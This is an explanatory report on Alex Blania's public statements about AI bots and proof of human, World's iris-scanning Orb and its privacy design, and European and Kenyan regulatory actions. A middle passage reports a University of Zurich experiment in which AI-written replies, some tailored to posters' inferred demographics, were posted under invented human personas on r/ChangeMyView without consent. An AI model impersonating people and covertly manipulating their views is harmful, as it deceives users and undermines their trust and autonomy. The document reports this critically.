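# Alex Blania's interviews and public talks on AI and human identity

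## Who is Alex Blania, and where has he set out his views?

Alex Blania is a German entrepreneur and the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, a company that photographs people's irises so they can later prove online that they are human. Its chairman is Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Since 2023 Blania has argued on podcasts, on stage and to reporters that AI systems will soon pass for people on the internet, and websites will then need a way to tell which accounts have a person behind them. His company sells such a tool, so he has a commercial interest in almost everything he says on the subject.

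Blania has degrees in industrial engineering and physics from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and then studied physics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), according to a biography OpenAI published with a talk he gave at the company in late 2023. In the talk, he said he had worked on quantum computers. According to *The Orb Will See You Now*, TIME's cover story of May 2025, he was doing research for a master's degree at Caltech in 2019 and spending many evenings reading the blogs of start-up figures such as Altman. He then received an email from Max Novendstern, an entrepreneur who had been discussing a global cryptocurrency network with Altman and was looking with him for technical people.

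Altman told Blania he was certain that AI smarter than people was coming, and that soon nobody could assume a human had made what they read, saw or heard online. He was also certain that cryptocurrency and other decentralised technologies (systems that no single company or government runs) would change the world, and that a cryptocurrency network needed enormous scale to be worth anything. Blania joined to lead the technical work and later became chief executive. He now has a second company with Altman, Merge Labs, which researches ways to connect brains to computers.

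### How a currency came to need an eye scanner

Altman's belief in scale shaped the first plan. According to TIME, he drew on the example of PayPal, which spent less than $10 million building its app and about $70 million on a referral scheme that paid $10 to each new user and $10 to whoever had invited them. Altman wanted to do the same with a new currency. The project would create its own coins and give them to people for signing up, and in theory each coin would gain value as more people joined.

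Any project that pays strangers to open accounts needs what computer scientists call Sybil resistance, a defence against one person posing as many. Blania said at OpenAI that Altman's original description of the idea ran to two or three pages, and that building a scanner was "the last thing we planned to do". The team came to it because they could not pay each person once without a way to tell people apart.

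The emphasis in his account of the founding has changed since then. In the OpenAI talk he gave two premises for the project: that artificial general intelligence would arrive and its wealth ought to reach everyone, and that decentralised finance could give billions of people more freedom. Bots on Twitter came up as another application of the identity check. In his a16z Show interview, transcribed in StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* (2026), he said instead that the founders had assumed from the outset that AI would pass the Turing test, meaning that it could pass for a person in conversation, and would act on the internet by itself. The two accounts are compatible, and TIME's version of the first meeting is consistent with both. But he gave all three years after the event, and he probably came to emphasise the bot problem because it had become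 easier to explain. He told TIME that before ChatGPT, most people, including Silicon Valley investors, had called the founders "very stupid or crazy or insane".

Accounts of the founding differ. Tools for Humanity's website gives the date as 2019 and names only Blania and Altman as founders, as does Fortune (2026). The biography at OpenAI adds Novendstern as a co-founder of the Worldcoin protocol, the project's underlying technology. In late 2023, Blania said he had started three and a half years earlier, about six months after Altman, which would be 2020. Presumably the idea and the email date from 2019, and the full-time work began a little later.

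The public launch followed on 24 July 2023, but not in the United States. Blania told TIME that Altman was "a very high profile target" and that the company preferred to let others fight American regulators over cryptocurrency. The company launched in the United States in April 2025, after the Trump administration relaxed the rules.

### What the company makes

Tools for Humanity is a for-profit company with more than 500 staff and headquarters in San Francisco and Munich. It builds World, an identity and payments network called Worldcoin until 2024. To enrol, a person installs World App on a phone and goes to an Orb, a sphere about the size of a beach ball with a camera in the middle. The person shows the Orb a code on the phone's screen and looks into the lens. The Orb checks that a living human is present, photographs the irises and turns the picture into a long string of binary digits,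 the iris code. The system then compares the iris code with those of everyone who enrolled before.

If it finds no match, the new user receives a World ID and some WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. The World ID is a credential kept on the user's phone. It shows a website, without revealing their name, that the holder is a human who has enrolled only once. The WLD given to a new user was worth about $42 at the time of the American launch.

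A World ID verifies an account but not the content it posts. TIME points out that even if everyone online had one, the internet could still fill up with machine-made text, images and video.

The range of products has since grown. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes a separate World ID app that handles three types of proof, including Proof of Human, which still requires a visit to an Orb. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next*, reports a version for business users of Zoom that lets people on a video call show they are not deepfakes (AI-made likenesses of real people). World has offered to put Orbs in its clients' offices so that staff can enrol at work.

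Almost all the available figures on the network's size come from Blania and the company. In late 2023 he said it had 2.3 million verified people and 300 Orbs. Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'*, based on an early 2026 interview, gives a figure of 17.8 million verified people among some 38 million app users. The company had aimed for 50 million verified people by the end of 2025, so it reached little more than a third of its target.

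Blania stands to gain if the network grows. The project has set aside about 75% of all WLD for people who enrol or refer others, and the remaining 25% goes to the company's backers and staff, including Blania and Altman. "I'm really excited to make a lot ..." he told TIME. Tools for Humanity could also charge fees to platforms that use World ID. Some early customers have a stake as well. Torpey notes that Pantera Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital have bought WLD, and World lists both Pantera and Bain Capital among its first partners for the Zoom product. Blania may still be right about bots, but his word, or an announcement of a new partner, is weak evidence of independent demand.

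### How the setting shapes the evidence

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that produces the a16z Show, is an investor in the project, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz took part in the April 2026 interview. The conversation was accordingly sympathetic. On privacy, the interviewer raised what he called "incorrect criticisms" of the eye scan and dismissed them before Blania answered. Blania then explained at length how the company splits up each iris code so that no single computer holds all of it. The interview is therefore useful for learning how he thinks the system works, but it is little help in judging whether his critics have a point.

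OpenAI was not a neutral host either, since its chief executive co-founded the project, and there were Orbs outside the room. But Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research, said at the start that he wanted to help listeners make an informed decision about using the Orbs. He asked about the sensitivity of biometric data, the project's difficulties in the United States and the alternatives to scanning eyes. The friendly audience also seems to have made Blania more candid. He called the project a "moonshot" with many ways to fail, and said that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, needed no defence in that room but put people off elsewhere.

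Hosts of cryptocurrency podcasts tend to share Blania's premise that a new coin is a sensible way to build a network. In Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025), one host called the usage figures "pretty impressive". The other asked why the project had not yet fixed the bot problem, and said that he had the app but had never gone to an Orb, partly because $50 in coins was too little and partly because of privacy. Blania replied that the network was still too small and that the company could not yet make enough Orbs. TIME had covered much the same growth two months earlier and reported his admission that enrolment was well behind schedule.

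TIME's article is the most searching of these sources. Its reporter worked on three continents, interviewed ten of the company's executives and investors, read hundreds of pages of company documents and enrolled at an Orb. Weeks later, the reporter discovered that users who ask for deletion cannot have everything derived from their iris code removed, and raised this with the company's chief privacy officer. But the article quotes Blania in single sentences chosen by someone else, so readers who want to follow his reasoning step by step need the long transcripts.

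He also adjusts what he says to his audience. At the 2025 summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, he urged companies to work closely with regulators and said he wanted more engineers inside the agencies, according to the association's staff. He had earlier told technologists at OpenAI that many governments would be unable to react to AI fast enough. The two views are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would get a lopsided picture of him.

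Published versions of Blania's remarks are not always exact or consistent. In Sourcery's headline quotation, he says that 99.9% of internet traffic "will be AI driven", but further down the same remark reads "99.9% or something". StationLM prints his forecast about the growth of bots twice, with a horizon of "probably a year" in the opening clips and "probably a year or two" later, which is a large difference for a forecast. OpenAI's transcript has him recommending "high-risk biometrics" where he plainly said "iris biometrics", and both OpenAI's and Bankless's transcripts turn "Sybil resistance" into "civil resistance".

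Alex Blania's other appearances are less fully documented in writing. Bloomberg's *The Eyeball-Scanning Plan Designed to Save Us From AI*, an Odd Lots podcast episode, has a summary on its page, as does his interview about the backlash to the launch with Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast. These summaries show which subjects he discussed but not what he claimed about them. The site Dria has a fragment of his conversation at StrictlyVC, an event for investors. Lifeboat Foundation's *At Last ft. Alex Blania and Sam Altman* lists the announcements from the American launch.

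| Date | Occasion | Interviewer or fellow speaker | Chief subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast | Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway | Proving humanness; basic income | Summary |
| July 2023 | Bankless podcast | The show's hosts, with Altman as fellow guest | Telling humans from bots | The hosts' recollection in the 2025 episode of Bankless |
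| After the launch of July 2023 | Unchained podcast | The show's host | Replies to critics | Summary with a short quotation |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI Forum | Miles Brundage | Purpose of the project; choice of the iris; basic income | Full transcript from OpenAI |
| January 2024 | StrictlyVC event, San Francisco | TechCrunch's senior crypto reporter | A "more friendly" Orb | Fragment of a transcript on Dria |
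| 2025 | Global Privacy Summit | Bojana Bellamy, with Altman by video | Anonymity; regulators | Staff report by IAPP |
| 30 April 2025 | "At Last" launch, San Francisco | Altman | American launch; new Orbs; partners | List of announcements from Lifeboat Foundation |
| May 2025 (interview in March) | Magazine cover story | A reporter for TIME | The company, its promises and its critics | Article with quotations |
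| 21 July 2025 | Bankless podcast | The show's hosts | Bots on social networks; shortage of Orbs | Full transcript |
| Early 2026 | Sourcery interview | Molly O'Shea | Human verification; Merge Labs | Write-up with quotations |
| 2 April 2026 | The a16z Show | Ben Horowitz and a colleague | Proof of human; privacy design | Full machine-made transcript from StationLM |

A few more interviews lack a firm date. He spoke to the podcast Epicenter before the 2023 launch. His conversation with Danny Fortson of The Sunday Times covers his September 2023 testimony to a parliamentary hearing in Nairobi and the decision not to offer the currency in America, so it must fall between that hearing and April 2025. These interviews can fill in his general outlook, but they are of little use for testing forecasts such as "within two years", which depend on when he made them.

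The table omits "Lift Off", World's product launch of April 2026, because Blania was not there. World had billed him as co-host, but Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, took his place on stage.

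## When does he expect people and machines to become indistinguishable online?

Blania thinks people and machines are already indistinguishable in written text, and he expects the same of live video by about the spring of 2027. Most of his other forecasts are about how much online activity will come from machines, and how soon, rather than whether anyone can recognise them.

In June 2023, before the project's public launch, the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast asked Blania whether a perfect copy of his voice and face was two or three years away. He replied that "partially we are already there", according to the transcript of *The Eye-Scanning Orb That Lets Humans Prove They’re Human*. He said a few organisations could already make such copies, but the technology had not spread because it was not yet fully open source (free for anyone to run and modify). With text, he thought people on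 Twitter might argue with a neural network for an hour without noticing.

He gives dates for AI's effects on the internet, but not for AGI itself. He put no date on AGI in that conversation, and at OpenAI later that year he said that AGI "is going to happen" without naming a year. In the same talk, which OpenAI Forum transcribed, he predicted that within two years people would start to see online services requiring proof of human. That was roughly right. By July 2025, he said, big companies that had not wanted to meet him a year earlier were asking for meetings.

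He has been less consistent about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In May 2025 he put it at least ten years away, according to TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025), an automated summary of his appearance on the technology talk show TBPN. Nine months later he told Sourcery that "we're probably in the last innings before superintelligence". The two remarks may refer to slightly different things, since the ten-year estimate was for a system that could fake a human iris well enough to fool the Orb. Still, both estimates suit his company, because together they imply that machines will soon make people need the Orb but won't be able to fool it for years.

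### The forecasts and their deadlines

Starting in 2025, Blania gave deadlines for many of his forecasts. The table counts each deadline from the date of the interview, which was March 2025 for TIME.

| Date and source | Forecast | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, TIME | The internet will change "very drastically" | March 2026 to March 2027 | Still open; he set no measure of "drastically" |
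| May 2025, TBPN Digest | Bot activity will grow about a hundredfold | May 2027 | Still open; he named no figure to check it against |
| July 2025, Bankless | A very capable open-source agent will appear | Early 2026 | Correct |
| July 2025, Bankless | The bot problem will then become ten times worse | None | Impossible to score without a starting figure |
| July 2025, Bankless | AI will drive well over 99% of everything online | None | Far off, if the measure is web requests |
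| February 2026, Sourcery | Platforms like X will become unusable without new technical solutions | February 2028 at the latest | Still open |
| April 2026, StationLM | Today's bots are less than 1% of what is coming | April 2027 to April 2028 | Still open |
| April 2026, StationLM | Anyone will be able to make convincing video fakes in real time | April 2027 | Still open |

Blania's mid-2025 forecast about open-source agents is his best. It was specific and correct, though not daring at the time. Sourcery reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user, had collected more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within months of its launch. OpenAI then hired its creator. Blania later said that OpenClaw, which he called by its earlier name, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had led many more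 platforms to contact him.

His forecast about live video is nearly as specific. By July 2025 he was citing reports of finance chiefs who had wired money after a video call with a fake of their chief executive. He expects such fakes to become cheap and easy enough for anyone to make. In February 2026 he was already saying this would happen within twelve months, so the earliest version of the forecast runs out in February 2027.

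TBPN Digest's summary gives two versions of the 1% figure. In the key points at the top, bots go from roughly 1% of internet content to over 90% within 24 months. In the body, present bot activity is 1% of what will exist in 24 months, and the 90% comes only "eventually". The body is probably closer to what he said, because it matches his wording on the a16z Show eleven months later.

The two versions differ widely. Suppose bots write one post in every hundred and people keep posting at the same rate. A hundredfold increase would give 100 bot posts for every 99 human ones, about half the total. To reach 90%, bots would have to write 891 posts for every 99 human ones, nearly nine hundred times as many as at the start. Even the smaller increase is steep, since a hundredfold rise in 24 months means doubling about every three and a half months.

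Blania's deadline also moves. In spring 2025 he predicted the great change in 12 to 24 months, and in April 2026 he said it was "probably a year or two" away. The two forecasts are consistent, because something that grows exponentially can always be about to become a hundred times larger. But listeners can't show that he is wrong if he gives the same horizon every year. The spring 2025 forecasts will be the first real test of how fast he thinks bots are multiplying, and the last of them falls due in May 2027.

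Altman describes the project differently. When TIME's reporter asked him about the founding idea that AI would make it harder for people to trust each other online, he said he was more interested in the good the company could create. "It's not like, 'Oh, we've got to avoid the bot overrun' or whatever," he added. The reporter suggested that Altman's answer might reflect his position, since OpenAI now promotes AI agents. Blania used to talk similarly. In 2023 he told Odd Lots that "we didn't start off to solve a threat", and he told the audience at OpenAI that Twitter's bots did not come close to outweighing the benefits of AI.

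### Requests, posts and accounts

Blania's largest estimates are also his vaguest. In July 2025 he said that AI would drive "way north of 99%" of everything on the internet, and by February 2026 he put the figure at 99.9% of traffic. An increase from 99% to 99.9% would take machine activity from 99 times human activity to 999 times.

It is often unclear what Blania is counting. A web request is a single call to a website for a page or a piece of data. A post or a video is published content. An account is an identity on a platform, and one person may run thousands of them. One can increase without the others. In April 2025 the foundation that runs Wikipedia disclosed that AI bots copying its pages were making the encyclopedia too costly to sustain, according to TIME. The bots made many requests but added no articles and needed no accounts. On the a16z Show, Blania described one man who published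 around a hundred AI-made videos a day on YouTube. Blania also mentioned a farm of thousands of phones that played videos all day, which inflated the audience without publishing anything.

The best recent data cover only requests. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported in 2026 that automated requests had overtaken human ones in May. It put the automated share at 57.4%, or about 1.3 automated requests for each human one. That ratio would have to grow more than 700-fold for the automated share to reach 99.9%. Automated requests include those from search engines and routine monitoring, which existed long before chatbots, so AI must account for less than 57.4% of all requests.

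The figure supports Blania's view of the trend, but it is weak evidence for his commercial argument, because an agent that looks up train times for its owner generates many requests without deceiving anyone. He accepts this, and told Bankless that an internet full of agents would be "amazing" for most purposes. He worries about places where people go to meet other people, and the relevant measure there is how many accounts have no person behind them.

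Outsiders find that number hard to establish. On Moltbook, an extreme case, one person reportedly registered some 500,000 agents, so the site's headline membership was a poor guide to how many people or separate systems were taking part. An overall percentage for the internet also hides differences between platforms. Blania expects Reddit, where strangers comment under invented names, to be affected earlier than Snapchat, where most people talk to friends.

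### Can a tailored machine change people's minds?

Blania told Bankless that accounts would post for months, build up a reputation and hold sensible conversations, and that the systems behind them would have enough information about each person to change that person's opinions. He considers this a greater danger than junk replies. In at least three interviews, he has cited an experiment by University of Zurich researchers as evidence.

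The researchers worked on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. For about four months from late 2024, they posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some replies were generic. For others, the researchers first used a second model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the AI tailored its argument accordingly. A third group came from a model trained on replies that had done well on the forum. The researchers measured success by the forum's deltas, which posters award to replies that have changed their view.

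In their draft results, the researchers reported that the tailored replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's own style 9%. Human users earned one about 3% of the time, hence TIME's "up to six times more successful". The tailoring that Blania stresses therefore added almost nothing. Persistence may explain part of the bots' lead over human users. One of the Bankless hosts pointed out that the bots had time to write long answers on a forum where most posts get little response. The people they replied to had also asked to hear the other side. According to TBPN Digest, Blania described the experiment as shifting the opinions of "entire subreddits" (Reddit's name for its forums), but the experiment measured individual posters on a single subreddit.

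The experiment caused a row because nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The AI accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators, who learned of the study only after it had ended, complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

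The draft results support Blania on AI's ability to persuade, but they don't test the slower danger he describes. The researchers measured how often a reply persuaded the original poster, not what an account could do after spending a year earning people's trust.

The experiment Blania keeps citing also does not show how much proof of human would help. On the a16z Show, he agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that it would be extremely useful for people at least to know when an AI was manipulating them. The Zurich team did not test that, because its accounts all posed as ordinary users. Blania may also be right that a limit on accounts could help by stopping one operator from posing as a crowd, but the experiment does not show that either.

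### How his forecasts for the network turned out

Blania has been much too optimistic about his own company's growth. Speaking at OpenAI in late 2023, when 2.3 million people had been verified, he hoped that "a couple million a week" would be joining a year later. By May 2025 the total was 12 million, an average of about 130,000 a week since then. TIME reported that month that the target was still 50 million by the end of 2025. The total was 14 million in July 2025 and 17.8 million in February 2026, and Blania put it at 18 million in April 2026.

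The network therefore added about six million people from May 2025 to April 2026, again about 130,000 a week. The average pace hardly changed, even though during this period the company opened in the United States, open-source agents spread and platforms began contacting the company. If the pace stays the same, the network will reach 50 million people around the end of 2030. Blania told Bankless that it would need roughly 100 million users to reach critical scale. At this pace, that would take about twelve years from April 2026.

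He tends to describe growth by citing surges in particular countries. In July 2025 he said that each user in Thailand was bringing in 1.7 or 1.8 others, enough for growth to sustain itself. Enrolment had surged in Argentina earlier that year and in Spain the year before. Since the worldwide pace stayed flat, either these surges must have faded or enrolment slowed elsewhere.

The number of active users is also uncertain. Blania told Bankless that nine to ten million of the verified people were active each month and made transactions on World Chain, the project's blockchain. Earlier in the interview, one of the hosts had read out the chain's own count of about 31,000 users that day. Even if a different 31,000 people used the chain every day, the monthly total would be less than a million. The larger figure probably includes people who only open the app.

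Blania blames the shortfall on the late American launch and a shortage of Orbs, which he expected to ease at the end of September 2025. The American plan was for 7,500 Orbs within twelve months of the April 2025 launch, and in July there were 200. But supply cannot explain all of the shortfall, because in central Seoul TIME's reporter found eight Orbs in one shop while passers-by looked bemused and few stopped to enrol. South Korea then had about 55,000 verified people, and the company was aiming for a million within a year.

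The number of Orbs he says he needs has also grown. In 2023 the goal was 50,000 for the whole project, which then had 300. In April 2026 he told the a16z Show that the United States alone would need roughly 50,000 to put people within 15 minutes of one. He planned to send Orbs to customers by motorbike in places such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and had already tried home visits in Buenos Aires. An Orb cost $4,000 to $5,000 to make in 2023, and he told Odd Lots he thought the price would fall below $500 "in a couple years". Nearly three years later he still listed "how do you make it cheap enough" among the hard problems. He had also expected many companies to be making their own Orbs within two or three years, but in April 2026 he still described building and placing them as his own company's job.

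Blania admits some of this. When the Bankless hosts asked him to grade the previous two years, he gave the company an A plus for its thesis and strategy and a B to C for operations. The grades seem fair, though a bit generous on strategy, since his plan depended on reaching scale quickly.

His forecast about partners has done better. In July 2025 he bet that "many of the services you care about" would use World ID within 12 to 24 months, or by July 2027 at the latest. Match Group, which owns Tinder, and the gaming company Razer had already signed up. Announcements in 2026 added Zoom, the electronic-signature company Docusign and banks. But an announced partner may use World ID very little. Tinder, for example, began with a test in Japan, where verified users get a badge.

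The host who prompted the bet had asked about X and Instagram. In April 2026 Blania still described X and Reddit as platforms that needed the technology, and he warned that future large integrations would start slowly. He had told Bankless that even after a big network adopted World ID, he expected it to begin as a status symbol for a minority of users, with a human badge and perhaps a higher place in the replies. He said verifying 10% to 40% of a platform's users would take longer, but he gave no date.

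## Why does he say that proof of human needs an iris scan?

On Bankless in July 2025 and on the a16z Show in April 2026, Blania argued for iris scans by explaining why he thought the other ways of telling people from machines would each fail. Most of his objections are sound, but they justify an iris scan only if websites must limit each person to exactly one account. Many websites could manage with a looser limit.

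### The checks he rejects

When the company started, one popular idea was to use people's online history to judge whether they were human. A website could look for accounts that were several years old and posted regularly. People who knew each other offline could also vouch for one another, which computer scientists call a web of trust. According to StationLM, Blania's team rejected both ideas almost at once because they assumed that AI would eventually do anything a person could do on a screen. An AI system could run a GitHub account and vouch for five other AI systems. The same reasoning rules out CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, since AI can solve those too.

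He dismisses webs of trust a little too quickly, because members could be required to meet in person before vouching for each other, which a machine can't do. But a website can check only that one account has vouched for another, not whether their owners have met, so a single dishonest member could let in any number of machines.

Blania objects to government IDs mainly because of free speech. He told Bankless that if social networks relied on them, people would lose the protection of anonymity, which would be "a horrible outcome". Some countries also have better ID systems than others. On the a16z Show, he praised Singapore's system but said it barely helps a company like Meta, which has three billion users around the world.

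Yet World itself accepts some government documents. "We're not like Orb maxis or anything," Blania told Bankless, and he called passports with chips the most promising alternative to the Orb. The chip carries a digital signature, which World can use to check that nobody has enrolled with the same passport before. On the a16z Show, he said that people who enrol this way stay anonymous because World also uses multi-party computation for passports. That considerably weakens his privacy objection. He still has a case against relying on passports, since many people don't have one with a chip, some have two, and a government could print extra ones for people who don't exist. Platforms can accept passports through World ID, but he said that "no one really did", which he attributed to stigma.

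### One face against millions

A phone's face check compares the person holding the phone with one stored record. A system that limits each person to one account has to compare every newcomer with everyone who enrolled before, and each comparison is another chance for error.

Suppose the system mistakenly matches two different people with probability p. The chance that a newcomer matches none of N enrolled people is (1−p)^N, so the chance that the system wrongly turns the newcomer away is 1−(1−p)^N. Blania gave no error rates in either interview, and the values of p below are only illustrations. The first population is the number of verified people he cited to Bankless, and the second is roughly everyone alive.

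| Chance that two strangers match (p) | Newcomer wrongly rejected, 14 million enrolled | Newcomer wrongly rejected, 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.9999% | Virtually 100% |
| One in a billion | 1.4% | 99.97% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0014% | 0.8% |

An error rate of one in a million is very good for a phone, which only has to distinguish its owner from the few strangers who might pick it up. In a network of 14 million people, the same rate would match a newcomer with 14 strangers on average. Even at one in a trillion, the system would wrongly turn away about 32 million people by the time 8 billion had tried to enrol.

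Blania called this "an exponential problem", but while the risk is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people enrolled. Each time the network doubles, p has to halve to keep the risk the same. A better face scanner could therefore handle more people than a poor one. But he is right that faces stop being distinctive enough long before irises do, and twins and close relatives make matters worse. He thinks faces and fingerprints would stop working after "tens of millions of users", a size that World, with 18 million, is only now approaching. He also told Bankless that the veins of the palm might work, so even he doesn't see the iris as the only candidate.

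The system can also fail to recognise someone who has already enrolled. Two photographs of the same eye never produce exactly the same code, so the system has to allow some difference between matching codes. If the company requires a closer match, the system will wrongly reject fewer new people but let more people enrol twice, so anyone judging the Orb needs both error rates.

### Does every website need one account per person?

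Blania's definition of proof of human is less strict than his argument for the iris scan. On the a16z Show he said that each person should have "ideally one account or a limited number of accounts". World already offers a weaker test that limits accounts, Face Check, which uses a selfie from an ordinary phone. He estimated that it might limit a person to 10 or 20 accounts instead of a hundred. For a forum under attack from one operator with 100,000 accounts, that limit would solve most of the problem.

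Strictly limiting each person to one identity matters more when each extra identity is worth money or a vote. World needs that limit because it pays people to enrol, but a social network that wants fewer bots does not need it.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader approach, a credential that shows a website its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. Governments or other trusted institutions could issue it, and it would not have to be biometric or work worldwide. With several issuers, one person might collect a handful of credentials but not thousands. TIME quoted the paper's warning about AI agents overwhelming other activity online and noted that its authors came from 25 universities, nonprofits and technology companies, including OpenAI. They were hardly hostile to the idea behind World, but they did not share Blania's view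 that the Orb is "the only way to get there".

His best reply is that deepfakes will defeat any check that relies on the user's own camera. He expects Face Check itself to break for that reason, and calls it a temporary way to reach scale. This is a good argument for making people enrol in person on a device they don't control, but it doesn't support irises in particular, because people can also show a passport or their palm in person.

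### How the Orb and World ID work

The Orb checks that a live person is standing in front of it by taking pictures in visible and infrared light and using a thermometer. Neural networks on the device check for signs of a fake, such as a screen showing someone else's eyes. A telephoto lens photographs the iris, and the resulting iris code is 12,800 binary digits long.

The Orb then splits the code into pieces and sends them to separate institutions. Blania named Berkeley, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, where he studied, and a company called Nethermind. In a simplified version, the Orb could hide the digit 7 by picking two random digits, say 4 and 8, and then choosing 5 as the third so that the total, 17, ends in 7. Anyone who has only two of the three digits learns nothing about the 7.

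The holders can still calculate with their pieces. If each adds its piece of one hidden number to its piece of another, together they hold the pieces of the sum, though none of them has seen either number. Comparing two iris codes takes more work and requires the institutions to exchange messages, but the principle is the same. This method is called multi-party computation, and its result is whether the newcomer matches anyone.

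If there is no match, World adds the newcomer's public key, a long number, to a list. The private key paired with it stays on the user's phone. When the user visits a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that its private key belongs to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. To stop a person from opening a second account on a website, systems of this type usually add a marker that is the same each time that person returns to the site but different on every other site.

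The Orb also sends the phone a signed photograph of the user's face. Blania compares enrolment to getting a passport, and later checks to showing it. In those later checks, the phone can compare the photograph with the face of whoever is holding the phone, which should stop people from selling their World IDs. He admits that this works less well on old Android phones, because an attacker can hold a deepfake up to the camera or feed one straight into the software. He said owners of such phones might have to go back to an Orb "a couple times a year". The company has struggled to supply enough Orbs for people's first visit, so repeat visits would be a heavy burden.

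### What could the company hand to a government?

Divya Siddarth, who founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME that the internet will need something like World ID. Her main question is whether such a system protects privacy or is centralised. She called a centralised system "a big security nightmare that enables a lot of surveillance".

One of the Bankless hosts asked Blania what the company could give an intelligence agency that asked about him. Blania said it could hand over the host's financial transactions, which are public on the blockchain anyway, and some records of app use, such as when he had been online and which screens he had opened. He said it could not provide the host's biometrics or a list of the places where he had used his World ID, because it has neither.

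That answer covers only Tools for Humanity. A government could also go to the institutions that hold the pieces, but it would need enough of them to cooperate. Blania said there were four such parties at the time and that he would like about 50, which would make getting that cooperation much harder. An official with access to an Orb could also scan the eyes of a person in custody to learn whether they had enrolled.

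The separation used to be weaker. The company introduced the split codes in May 2024. According to the Bavarian data protection authority's order of December 2024, published in English as BayLDA (2025), one of the parties to the computation was then a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, the body legally responsible for the data. Both that subsidiary and Tools for Humanity had signed contracts that penalised merging the pieces. Using outside universities is a clear improvement on relying on a promise between allied organisations.

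Blania told Bankless that "there's no database or anything that can get compromised". But the foundation kept iris codes as plain text in a database from the launch on 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024, and BayLDA reprimanded it for doing so. The foundation replied that its security was well above industry standards and that a thief could not have linked a code to a person.

### What remains after deletion

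TIME's reporter found that users could not have all their data deleted. The institutions keep the pieces they hold, and the company removes only the iris code on the phone, so the system still recognises a user who goes back to an Orb. Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, said that the pieces are anonymous and therefore no longer personal data, and that full deletion would destroy the rule of one ID per person. Someone suspended from a platform could delete their data and enrol again, or collect the free coins, sell them and come back for more.

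Kieran is right about the mechanics, since a system can't turn away repeat visitors if it keeps nothing about them. But users might not regard the pieces as anonymous, because World keeps them so that it can recognize the same person years later.

BayLDA ordered the foundation to erase both the iris codes and the split pieces collected through its European business up to 13 December 2024, to ask for explicit consent in future, and to give people a way to have their data deleted. The foundation had argued that the codes were not legally biometric data, because it used them to establish that someone was a person, not which person. It had also argued that nobody else could recreate a code, since that would take an Orb's camera and a secret algorithm. That secrecy seems hard to reconcile with the company's assurance, reported by TIME, that the Orb is open-source so outsiders can check its privacy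 claims.

In Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*, Kieran said the decision was about storage methods the company had abandoned. That is only partly true, because eight points of the order deal with the split pieces. The company appealed and asked for a ruling on whether its methods meet the European Union's legal definition of anonymisation (Euronews, 2024).

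The regulator has since sounded more favourable. Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff* quotes BayLDA's president, Michael Will, as saying in mid-2025 that the data would count as anonymous if nobody had all the pieces and this was "really enforceable and really guaranteed". He planned to have outside scientists examine the system. The appeal was still before a Bavarian court at the time, and there is no sign of a judgment since. The order's deadlines start only once it becomes final, so the appeal has delayed the deletions. The listed penalties for ignoring the order total €440,000, a modest sum for a project that has raised $244 million, though BayLDA reserved the right to impose fines as well.

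World's German Orbs were out of service by July 2025. In October, the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works told Austria's regulator that World's website still listed its German activities as suspended, and asked for an emergency ban in Austria (*Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“*, 2025).

Spain's data protection agency had already ordered the company to stop collecting data in March 2024. AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) reports that in June the company made a binding promise to stay out of the country until Bavaria's data protection authority had decided. The company planned to return in February 2026 with a site in Barcelona and rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of coins. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that the agency responded with a formal warning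 and the company postponed the opening.

PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) describes the regulator's doubts about "personal custody", the company's term for keeping biometric data on the user's phone. Users can reach the data only through the company's app, so the regulator did not think they fully controlled it. The regulator also said that the company's risk assessment must consider whether something other than biometrics would work as well. Blania has argued on podcasts for years that nothing else would, but European law requires the company to make that argument in writing, with evidence.

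In July 2025 he told Bankless that the regulators' inquiries had ended well or would "pretty soon". This was too optimistic even at the time, because BayLDA had issued its order seven months earlier and a Kenyan court had ruled against the company in May.

### The Kenyan case

Kenya suspended the project on 2 August 2023, nine days after the worldwide launch. Officials worried about privacy and security, and about whether people understood what would happen to their data. Blania testified at a parliamentary hearing in Nairobi that September. Prosecutors dropped their investigation in June 2024, according to TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023*, but the company did not resume collecting data there.

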